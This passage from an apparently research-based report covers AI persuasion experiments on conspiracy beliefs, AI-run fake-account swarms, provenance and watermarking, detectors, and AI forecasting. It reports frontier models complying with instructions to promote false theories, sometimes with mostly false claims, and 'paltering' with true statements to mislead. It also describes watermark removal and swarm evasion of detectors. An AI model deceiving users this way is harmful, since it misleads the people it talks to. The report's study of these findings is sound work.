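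The first experiment used a variant of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed by further training. The AI raised belief by 13.6 points when instructed to promote a participant's chosen theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when instructed to refute it, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Large changes of mind were more common after refutation, with 16 per cent of participants moving by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent after promotion. But participants thought the promoting AI had stronger arguments and gave them more new information, and their trust in AI rose more after it had misled them than after it had corrected them. They had chosen theories they found partly credible, and people find it more pleasant to talk to an AI that agrees with them.

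OpenAI's standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, did much the same. When instructed to promote a theory, it complied in 97 per cent of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points. When it refuted a theory, belief fell by 12.9 points. One participant's confidence that the government controls people's behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft rose from 49 to 99 per cent.

The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened, and a second AI rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, which left it slightly below where it had started. The participant who had reached 99 per cent dropped to 10. This is encouraging about people's willingness to be corrected, but the conditions were ideal, and someone misled by a chatbot at home will rarely have any of them. The correction came immediately, nobody could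 skip it, and the second AI had the full transcript and the first one's secret instructions.

For the third experiment, the researchers kept the standard model but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Refutation worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but promotion now raised it by only 4.6. In about 15 per cent of the promoting conversations, the model failed to make the case for the theory, often arguing against it instead, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, promotion kept 64 per cent of its earlier strength. By a rough calculation from these figures, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the lost effect, and the model switching sides accounts for the rest. The comparison is weaker because the researchers did not register this experiment separately in advance and its participants were on average about eleven years younger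 than those in the second.

Under the new instruction, only 5.9 per cent of the promoting claims were false, down from 22.8 per cent, but belief still rose. The model was *paltering*, or using true statements to create a false impression, like a seller who mentions that a car passed its last inspection but not that the inspection was three years ago. A fact-checker who checked each sentence separately would find few errors.

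The fourth experiment used newer frontier models with their normal safeguards. The table shows what happened when the researchers told these models to promote a theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False share of its claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
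| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Claude, Grok and Gemini also lowered belief by 17 to 25 points when told to refute a theory. Of these three, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and was at least as persuasive as the others, which again suggests that a misleading argument does not need many false claims. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it was told to promote. A capable model can therefore resist such an instruction, but the other three developers' models did not.

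The results favoured truth more when participants wrote an imaginary social media post and said whether they would share it. After a refuting conversation, the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. After a promoting conversation, the share willing to post in favour rose by no more than 9 points with any model, an increase that could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, since spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. If real posts follow the same pattern, corrections would spread more readily than false beliefs.

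### More persuasive, less accurate

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, and the models in these experiments had little or no special training in persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a model persuasive about ordinary politics. They had 19 models argue about 707 issues with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared these ratings with those of people no AI had tried to persuade.

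Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training made models about 1.6 points more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to a person's views and background, a common fear about AI propaganda, added less than half a point. The model's instructions made more difference. Instructing it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply instructing it to be persuasive. Instructions to appeal to moral values, or to encourage people to talk about their own experiences, were less effective than the simple instruction to persuade.

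Training after the main phase made the largest difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, believed to be the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points, more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose from at least twelve drafts at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, the same as the older version of GPT-4o. A company with better training methods could therefore gain an advantage in shaping opinion. A group with little money could do the same with an open-weight model, without having to get past a large developer's safeguards.

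The most persuasive methods all led the model to make more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise, and the accurate share dropped from 78 to 62 per cent. This meant nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two. The newer version's claims were also 12.5 percentage points less likely to be accurate than the older version's.

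The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the models persuade. When the researchers told one large model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made it more accurate without changing how persuasive it was. A likely explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that a model pushed to keep producing facts runs out of those it can recall reliably and adds plausible-sounding claims. So a truthful model can still be persuasive, but a campaign that trains a model only to persuade may make it less truthful even if it never asks for false claims.

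The link between facts and persuasion may not hold for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tried the same fact-heavy instruction on seven models from 2025, with 19,145 participants. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less persuasive. With GPT-4.1, the share of people who changed sides because of the conversation fell from about 17 to 13 per cent.

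### Whether truth has an advantage

Finnveden's test is whether an AI persuades better when its claims are true. GPT-4o failed this test in its standard form but came closer to passing when instructed to be accurate.

People seem to be poor at favouring true arguments over false ones, because they can seldom check a claim in the middle of a conversation. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked participants difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with AI advisers, some consistently right and others consistently wrong. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned whom to trust, and followed the reliable adviser 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always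 wrong persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, and the one that was always right did no better, at 38 per cent. True arguments were more persuasive than false ones only among people who were already very confident of their answer. People rarely get such feedback when they discuss political claims or conspiracy theories.

In the conspiracy experiments, the clearest advantage for truth in private belief came from choices made by the people who control models. The researchers instructed a model to be accurate, and OpenAI built safeguards into GPT-5.2 that held even when the instructions allowed lying. Users generally cannot see a model's instructions or training. They would also have had trouble telling the two versions of GPT-4o apart by how convincing they were, because the conversations that misled people felt at least as informative as those that corrected them. The owner of a widely used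 model therefore largely decides whether its persuasive power favours the truth.

### Outside the survey

Nearly all of this evidence comes from paid survey participants. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could stop after two exchanges but averaged seven, which suggests some interest in the discussion. It is much less clear whether people would hold such conversations in ordinary life. Costello, Pennycook and Rand doubted that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot, and those who did might already have doubts.

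The same problem complicates comparisons with ordinary propaganda. Chen and colleagues found that talking to an AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees reserved for state residents by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted no more than a minute, and viewers only had to watch. A campaign can show a video to millions of people who never looked for it, while a conversation requires someone willing to take part. The video may therefore change more votes overall, even if it persuades each person less.

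Trials that record what people do can answer some of these questions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues cite a trial in which Hou and colleagues (2025) gave parents a chatbot about vaccines and studied whether more of their daughters were vaccinated against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Parents are less likely to vaccinate a daughter just to please a researcher than to say what the researcher wants to hear.

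Surveys also differ on how long the effects last. The drop in conspiracy beliefs held for two months, but only 36 to 42 per cent of the shift in political opinions remained after one month. Politics may differ because people keep hearing the other side. The experiments that misled people about conspiracies could not measure how long the false beliefs would last, because the researchers had a duty to correct them and did so before anyone left the study.

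## Tracing sources and detecting fake accounts and media

Fact-checks and debunking conversations address a message's claims, but people also judge a message by who seems to be speaking and how many others seem to agree, and AI can fake both. Even the bridging algorithm behind Community Notes only works if its raters are separate people. Some defences therefore check where a file came from, or whether an account belongs to a real and independent person, rather than whether a claim is true.

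### Fake people and false majorities

*Synthetic media* are pictures, video, sound or text that AI has generated or altered. A *deepfake* is a synthetic picture or recording that passes for a real person or event. In March 2026 American Republicans published an advertisement in which James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate, appeared to read out his old tweets and say how much he loved one of them, though he had never said this. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Unia każe oznaczać treści AI* (2026), the only sign that the video was fake was a small "AI GENERATED" caption in one corner.

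*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) defines a *malicious AI swarm* as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue a shared aim while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions and work across platforms with little human oversight. Suppose fifteen new accounts on a town's online forum, each with its own style and hobbies, gradually begin to post doubts about the same election result. A reader may count fifteen independent opinions even though one operator runs all the accounts. Swarms could also flood the web with text meant for AI models to learn from. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that few humans visit.

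According to a *New York Times* investigation that *The Jerusalem Post* summarised in September 2026, groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts. US officials said the agents handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. One of the firms, IntelEye, bought 10,000 accounts, about 1,000 of which worked. Its co-founder called the project defensive research and said the agents had little success. According to Media Confidential's *Fake Avatars Flooding Social Media* (2026), the *Times* had earlier counted at least 304 AI-generated pro-Trump influencers on TikTok.

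Even so, Schroeder and Badji (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, saw no clear evidence in October that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Throughout 2024–2026, Two Six Technologies, an American company that tracks such operations, counted 5,000 to 11,000 inauthentic accounts on X for Russia and a similar number for China. The number of posts from these accounts fell by half, and the company thinks their operators use AI to write better posts, not more of them. But analysts can count only the accounts they recognise, so these figures would miss a well-disguised swarm.

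It is also unclear how much these campaigns change people's minds. During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. In 2026 OpenAI disrupted a campaign that used ChatGPT to promote a fake research institute. The institute had copied 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled, and its posts reached few people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) still treats the effect on public opinion as an open question.

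### Signed records of a file's origin

Forethought's provenance tracing would follow a claim back through its citations. A *provenance record* links a file to the camera or program that made it. The main standard is called Content Credentials, and it comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It works in four steps:

1. When a camera or program saves a picture, it attaches a note about how the picture was made.
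2. It adds a *hash* to the note, a short code calculated from the picture that changes if anyone alters the picture.
3. It signs the note with a secret key. Other people can check the signature but cannot forge it.
4. The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks up whose key it was.

If someone changes a number plate in the picture but leaves the old note attached, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. An editing program that supports the standard can add a signed note about the change, so viewers can see the file's history. But a screenshot or a change of format can remove the notes. Billions of other pictures never had any, so missing notes are not evidence of forgery. A valid note also does not prove that a scene was genuine, because a camera will sign a photograph of a staged event.

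The system needs makers of cameras, editing programs and AI models to sign files, and platforms to keep the records and show them. By early 2026 C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates, though The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* calls adoption uneven. TikTok joined its steering committee in July, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). The British government is testing the system on some of its own content, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. Membership figures do not show how many pictures still have their records when people see them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) encourages platforms to preserve the records but does not require them to.

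Records can also expose people. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a film-maker sends footage of a labour dispute to a press freedom organisation, intending to stay anonymous. Her editing software has attached her name to the file by default, and the setting that turns this off is in a menu she has never opened. WITNESS also warns that a government could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials, which would need no changes to the standard.

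### Watermarks in the content itself

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it survives copying that would remove an attached note. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the company's version, adapted from Google DeepMind's SynthID. A language model often has several good candidates for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about cold weather. Normally a random number determines the choice, but a watermarked model uses a secret key and the last few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether they match the pattern.

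Suppose, to simplify, that a text contains 100 choices between two equally likely words, and the watermark's key picks one word from each pair. A person writing without the key would match about 50 of the picks, and the model would match all 100. If an editor then replaces half of these words at random, about 75 matches remain, which a human would reach by luck less than once in a million texts. With only 12 choices, the same editing leaves about nine matches, which a human would reach by luck about 7 per cent of the time. Real editing removes more matches, because each pick also depends on the words before it. A complete rewrite removes the watermark. CREATe, a British research centre, reports that a developer has already released a tool that he says can remove Claude's watermark.

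The watermark is also weaker where a model has few good choices for what to write next. It has only one after "2 + 2 =", and exact passages and computer code limit its choices in a similar way. A watermark shows only that Claude probably processed the text. If Claude translates an article that a person wrote, the translation carries a watermark because Claude chose every word of it.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark what their AI systems generate. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code, which calls for a signed record plus a watermark for pictures, sound and video, and a watermark alone for plain text. According to the European Commission, 266 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed at least one part of the code by 18 November. In August, however, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks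 signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that OpenAI's watermarking still covered mainly images and audio.

These rules do little about swarms. The Code exempts very short text and requires a watermark only above 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, which is longer than most social media comments. The operators in the *New York Times* investigation used open-weight Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. DeepSeek is not on the Commission's list of signatories, and people who run a model on their own machines can often turn off its watermark. Watermarks can therefore identify much of what ordinary users generate, but a determined propagandist can avoid them.

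Checking for a watermark also depends on the company that holds the key. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that a checker currently has to try each company's system in turn. Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed record, but Anthropic limits its text detector to approved organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers (*How Claude marks AI-generated content*). Results on short texts can mislead, and a propagandist with an open detector could keep rewriting a text until it passed, but the limit leaves most readers unable to check a text themselves. A shared system would be more convenient, and Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's SynthID. Sharing SynthID would also make more of the world's checking depend on Google's technology.

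### Detectors and their false alarms

A *classifier* needs no cooperation from whoever made the content. Its developers train it on real and fake examples until it can detect differences, such as odd shadows or phrases common in AI text. It then scores each new item, and its operator decides what score counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items. Accuracy can fall when a new generator makes different mistakes or when compression obscures the signs of fakery. The Code's drafters judged in June 2026 that such detectors were not yet mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements.

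When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose 1 per cent of a million posts are fake, and a detector catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of genuine posts. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes, but also 19,800 of the 990,000 genuine posts, so about two thirds of its flags are wrong.

| Use of the detector on a million posts | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
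|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of posts are fake | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 20% of posts are fake | 190,000 | 16,000 | 92% |
| 1% are fake, and a second test must agree | 9,025 | 396 | 96% |

The same detector is much more useful on posts that are already suspect, for instance because readers have questioned them. A second test also helps, but the figures in the last row are for one that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, so two detectors that both misjudge blurry video would do worse.

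Figures from working platforms are scarce. Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake, though these mistakes affected less than one in a thousand pieces of content overall. The figures cover every kind of rule-breaking, so they do not measure how well Meta detects fakes. For only one in ten of its flags to be wrong, the detector in the first row would have to flag about 0.1 per cent of genuine posts instead of 2 per cent. Mistakes can be hard to correct. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) found that people who lost their accounts could often appeal only to another AI.

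Other detectors look for coordination between accounts. They compare what each account posts and when, then estimate how likely independent people would be to behave so similarly. Thirty strangers are unlikely to share the same obscure link within a minute of each other every night by chance. A comment under Schneier's *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (2025) describes an investigation that began with 37 X accounts that had key similarities. A swarm can avoid this kind of detection by giving every account its own vocabulary, interests and posting hours. Detectors may also flag genuine protesters who coordinate to post the same slogan at once.

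Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor for coordination continuously, under outside audit. They expect this to make swarms costlier to run and easier to discover, but not to stop every one. One advantage is that nobody has to rule on what is true. But platforms have a reason to ignore fake accounts, which inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. If governments force platforms to act, officials could use the rules to punish those they dislike. Schroeder and colleagues suggest enforcing the rules commercially, for example by withholding advertising from platforms that do not comply.

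### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Limiting each person to one account would directly reduce the size of a swarm of fake accounts. *Proof of personhood* is evidence that an account belongs to a unique person, ideally without revealing who. In a typical design, an issuer checks that someone is real and has not enrolled before, perhaps with a passport or an iris scan, and puts a digital credential on their phone. When the person joins a platform, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential. It also sends a code that is always the same for that person on that platform but different on every other platform. The platform can then refuse a second account without learning the person's name, and two platforms cannot use the codes to match their users.

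This would have made IntelEye's 10,000 accounts much harder to get, but credentials can be rented or stolen. If a bought account costs $1 and a rented credential $50, the price of a thousand-account campaign rises from $1,000 to $50,000, which would deter a prankster but not a government. Someone with a valid credential can also let an AI write every post. Some campaigns also use real people. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre whose Russian operators recruited researchers in Latin America. The recruits, who apparently worked in good faith and did not know who was behind the centre, would have passed any test of personhood.

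The privacy risk depends on how the credentials are designed. Even if platforms learn nothing about their users, the issuer may hold a database of passports or iris scans, and people can't change their irises if the scans are stolen. A badly designed system might let the issuer see where people use their credentials, which would end anonymous accounts for dissidents and whistleblowers. People who lack identity documents or refuse a scan could lose access to public debate.

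The issuer also gains a lot of power. It could deny a critic a credential or cancel one, and if every large platform required it, the critic would lose access to all of them at once. A dishonest issuer could also invent people. A government that created 10,000 false identities would have a swarm of accounts that every platform accepted as human. Using several independent issuers reduces both dangers, because a person rejected by one can go to another, and platforms can stop trusting an issuer that cheats. But it also loosens the limit on accounts. With five issuers, one person could collect five credentials, though an operator who wanted 1,000 accounts would still need the credentials of at least 200 people.

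## Forecasts made by AI

Fact-checks, debunking conversations and provenance records deal with past events, but many public decisions depend on future ones, such as whether a ceasefire will hold or a new virus will reach a country. Anyone can check a forecast's accuracy once the outcome is known. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock began doing this in the 1980s. He collected experts' predictions about politics and economics and found that they were barely better than chance. He later identified a small group of people who did much better. A *superforecaster* is a person with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, and AI systems now do about as well.

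### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80 per cent therefore scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

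The squaring rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who says so can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. One who says 100 per cent or 60 per cent can expect a worse score of 0.20. But the score also depends on the questions. Anyone can score close to zero on easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so two scores are directly comparable only if both forecasters answered the same questions.

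### How the systems work

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that takes it through the steps a careful human would follow. It first splits the question into smaller ones. If the question is whether a country will hold its election by June, the smaller ones might be whether parliament has set a date, whether the election commission has the money, and how often the country has postponed elections before. It then searches for evidence on each and uses what it finds to choose its next searches.

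*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that keeps a written summary of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions, and revises the summary after every search. Keeping the summary made two of Google's Gemini models more accurate but did not help OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

A single run is unreliable because it may miss an important article or start from the wrong historical frequency, so developers run the system several times and combine the answers. Suppose one run gives a probability of 60 per cent and another gives 100, which average to 80. If the event happens, the separate forecasts score 0.16 and 0, an average of 0.08, while the combined forecast scores 0.04. If the event does not happen, the separate forecasts score 0.36 and 1, an average of 0.68, while the combined forecast scores 0.64. In both cases the combined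 forecast has a lower, and therefore better, score than the separate forecasts have on average.

The last step is calibration. Language models tend to give forecasts that are too close to 50 per cent, such as 60 per cent for an event that deserves 85, so a formula moves the forecasts further from 50. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) raises the odds to the power of 1.73, which turns a forecast of 80 per cent (odds of 4 to 1) into one of 92 per cent (about 11 to 1). The correction makes a forecast worse when the original is on the wrong side of 50 per cent.

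Alur and colleagues, at a laboratory belonging to the hedge fund Bridgewater, measured what each step contributed on 498 questions that superforecasters had also answered.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| AI without search | 0.1230 |
| One AI run with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Ten runs plus a supervisor | 0.1125 |
| The same after calibration | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters | 0.1110 |

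The supervisor is another AI agent that looks up the facts on which the ten runs disagree. A model that only read the ten runs and settled on an answer scored 0.1168, worse than their average, because it gave too much weight to eccentric opinions. The gap between the finished system and the superforecasters is small enough to be due to chance.

Such tests use events whose outcomes people already know, so the answer can leak into the search results. A search for analysis of a company's shares may return an article dated before the cut-off that someone has since updated with the later price. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65 per cent of their search results leaked in this way. Even when they assumed the system knew nothing about the questions most affected, its score got worse by less than 1 per cent. Questions about future events avoid the problem.

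### The claim of parity

ForecastBench uses questions of that kind. It is the only test that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute, whose president is Tetlock, announced in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41 per cent of the time. The result is consistent with parity, but also with a small lead for either side.

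Half of the questions are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from statistics such as share prices and conflict records. AI has an advantage on these because it can look up a lot of data quickly. The other half are *market questions*, taken from public forecasting sites, including prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 36 cents then implies a chance of about 36 per cent. Market questions more often concern one-off events that call for judgement. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions too, which no AI had done before.

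ForecastBench scores forecasts as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect foresight earns 100 and answering 50 per cent to every question earns 50. Harford reports that by October superforecasters were at 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems at 68.8, both closer to the score for guessing than to a perfect one. Ordinary people were at 62.8 and standard chatbots a little above 61.

### Objections and replies

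Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, makes the fullest case against the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives, and earlier research found that teams do better than individuals. The institute acknowledges that the baseline is old, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

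The human baseline is also old, so the AI systems have answered different questions from the humans. ForecastBench adjusts for differences in difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's data, reports that the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's best system got −0.0220. This method can favor forecasters who answered more of the uncertain questions, because Dominus found that forecasters gain most where the market is least certain. However, correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score by only 0.0006, so this bias does not explain the result. A bigger limitation is that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been settled.

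Some superforecasters also suspect luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who pointed out that, with new AI entries every two weeks, an entry would eventually beat the human score by chance. Luck could explain a single winner, but it is a less convincing explanation for the 17 entries that ranked above superforecasters on an early leaderboard of dataset questions. However, some of those entries came from the same developer.

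The most damaging objection is that a system could do well on ForecastBench by copying the market price, which forecasters are given from ten days before their answers are due. Forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, where 1 would be a perfect match. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. None did demonstrably better once the test allowed for the number of entries. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 on the index without the price and 68.1 with it, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying it unchanged.

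The superforecasters also had the prices, so the systems' access to them does not make the comparison unfair. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to beating the market, and both pass a less strict test that treats each as the only entry. There is also evidence that a good system adds information to a market price. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111. A weighted mix of the two, about one third AI, did better than either, at 0.106. Most systems therefore add nothing to a good price, but the best add a little. Many important questions in public decisions have no market, and a system that depends on prices may do much worse on them.

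### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. Its professional forecasters, chosen for their track records, answer the same questions as the bots in the same period. In the spring 2026 round, ten professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The organisers hid these forecasts from the bots. They picked the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, so a bot could not make the team through lucky answers on the questions used to compare the teams. Each team's forecast was normally the median of its members' answers.

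For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points a question in the summer 2026 round, equivalent to giving the actual outcome an 80 per cent chance when the bots gave it 79.8 per cent. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear 93.5 per cent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points, equivalent to 80 per cent against about 65 per cent.

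The objections about an old baseline, different questions and humans working alone do not apply to this contest. The objection about prices still partly applies, because the bots search the web and may find published odds. A modest difference in skill also remains possible. The spring round had only 99 shared questions, and its result was consistent with anything from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so the best individual forecasters are still human. But Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's contests in July as evidence that professionals led "by a large margin", and the spring and summer results no longer support that.

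AI forecasts would be useful even if they were only as accurate as human ones, because they are much cheaper and faster. Anthony Vassalo, who helps run a forecasting programme at the research organisation RAND, said in an article excerpted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2025) that human forecasters would need months just to make initial forecasts on all the questions RAND follows. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a commercial system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system read 212 sources and gave a probability of 7 per cent, which took five minutes and cost $8.

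### What public decisions need

Officials usually want to know what will happen if they act. This calls for a *conditional forecast*, the probability of one event given another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers Alexander interviewed thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were preparing a new test.

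Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a city has had 100 winters, 20 of them with severe flu. It closed its schools in 16 of the severe winters and 4 of the mild ones. Its hospitals were overwhelmed in 8 of the 16 severe winters with closures, in 3 of the 4 severe winters without them, and never in a mild winter. In severe winters, the risk was therefore lower with closures (50 per cent) than without them (75 per cent). Yet across all winters, hospitals were overwhelmed in 40 per cent of those with closures and only about 4 per cent of those without, because the city mostly closed schools when the flu was already bad. A mayor who saw only the conditional forecast could wrongly conclude that closing schools causes hospitals to be overwhelmed.

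A forecaster can reduce this error by making separate forecasts for severe and mild winters, and for every other condition that matters. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for AI. Checking the forecasts is harder, because nobody can rerun a winter with the schools open. The Forecasting Research Institute is experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. Forecasting well in the game would be only indirect evidence that AI can forecast the effects of real policies.

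Long-range forecasts are difficult for a similar reason. A second AI system gave 8.8 per cent for the question about colds, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10. This agreement is reassuring, but all three forecasts could share a mistake, and nobody will know until 2040. The Metaculus contests cover events a few months away, so they are weak evidence of accuracy over decades. Forecasters also seem to do badly on some unusual subjects. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. Alexander reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which is stronger evidence than a single surprise.

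Some questions may never get a clear answer. The United States does not routinely count colds across the whole population, so even in 2040 people may disagree about whether the number has halved. Metaculus had to annul 30 of the 327 questions in its spring contest, although people had written them to be scored. Important public questions, such as whether a reform has made a country's courts fairer, are usually vaguer. Forecasters can instead predict something measurable, like the length of trials, but accurate forecasts of it may not help decision-makers.

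Officials also have to be able to use a forecast. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that a single probability is of little use to them, because they need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. He works with an AI forecasting company and thinks AI could help by answering follow-up questions that would take human experts too long. Harford warns that officials who only read the result could miss what they would learn from working through a forecast with experts. AI forecasts would also need what the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends for human crowd forecasts in national security: a simple way for policymakers to request them, training in how to read them, and reviews of whether they affected decisions.

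There is little public evidence that governments use AI forecasts in this way. Fortune (2024) reported that a contractor, Rhombus Power, used AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for a US government client four months ahead, with 80 per cent certainty. That forecast would earn a Brier score of 0.04, but one success is weak evidence of accuracy without the contractor's other forecasts, and it does not show that any official acted differently as a result. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) explains to American intelligence analysts how forecasting could fit their existing methods, which suggests that agencies are interested but still working out how to use it.

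### Published and private forecasts

Traders have a more immediate use for accurate forecasts. One founder told Alexander that his company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another said his was beating the stock market by 25 per cent, though Alexander noted that this could be luck. These profits depend on knowing something before other people do. If a contract costs 40 cents and a system estimates the chance of the event at 60 per cent, a buyer can expect to make 20 cents on each contract. If the company publishes its forecast first, the price will probably rise towards 60 cents and most of the profit will disappear.

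Trading gives the public some information, because heavy buying pushes the price up, but the price doesn't show why traders are buying, and this works only where a market exists. A fund whose AI predicted an epidemic could buy shares in a vaccine maker and tell nobody about the forecast. Health officials might notice the rising share price without learning which virus to look for. If the fund published the forecast and its evidence, officials could start testing travellers, and other experts could point out mistakes.

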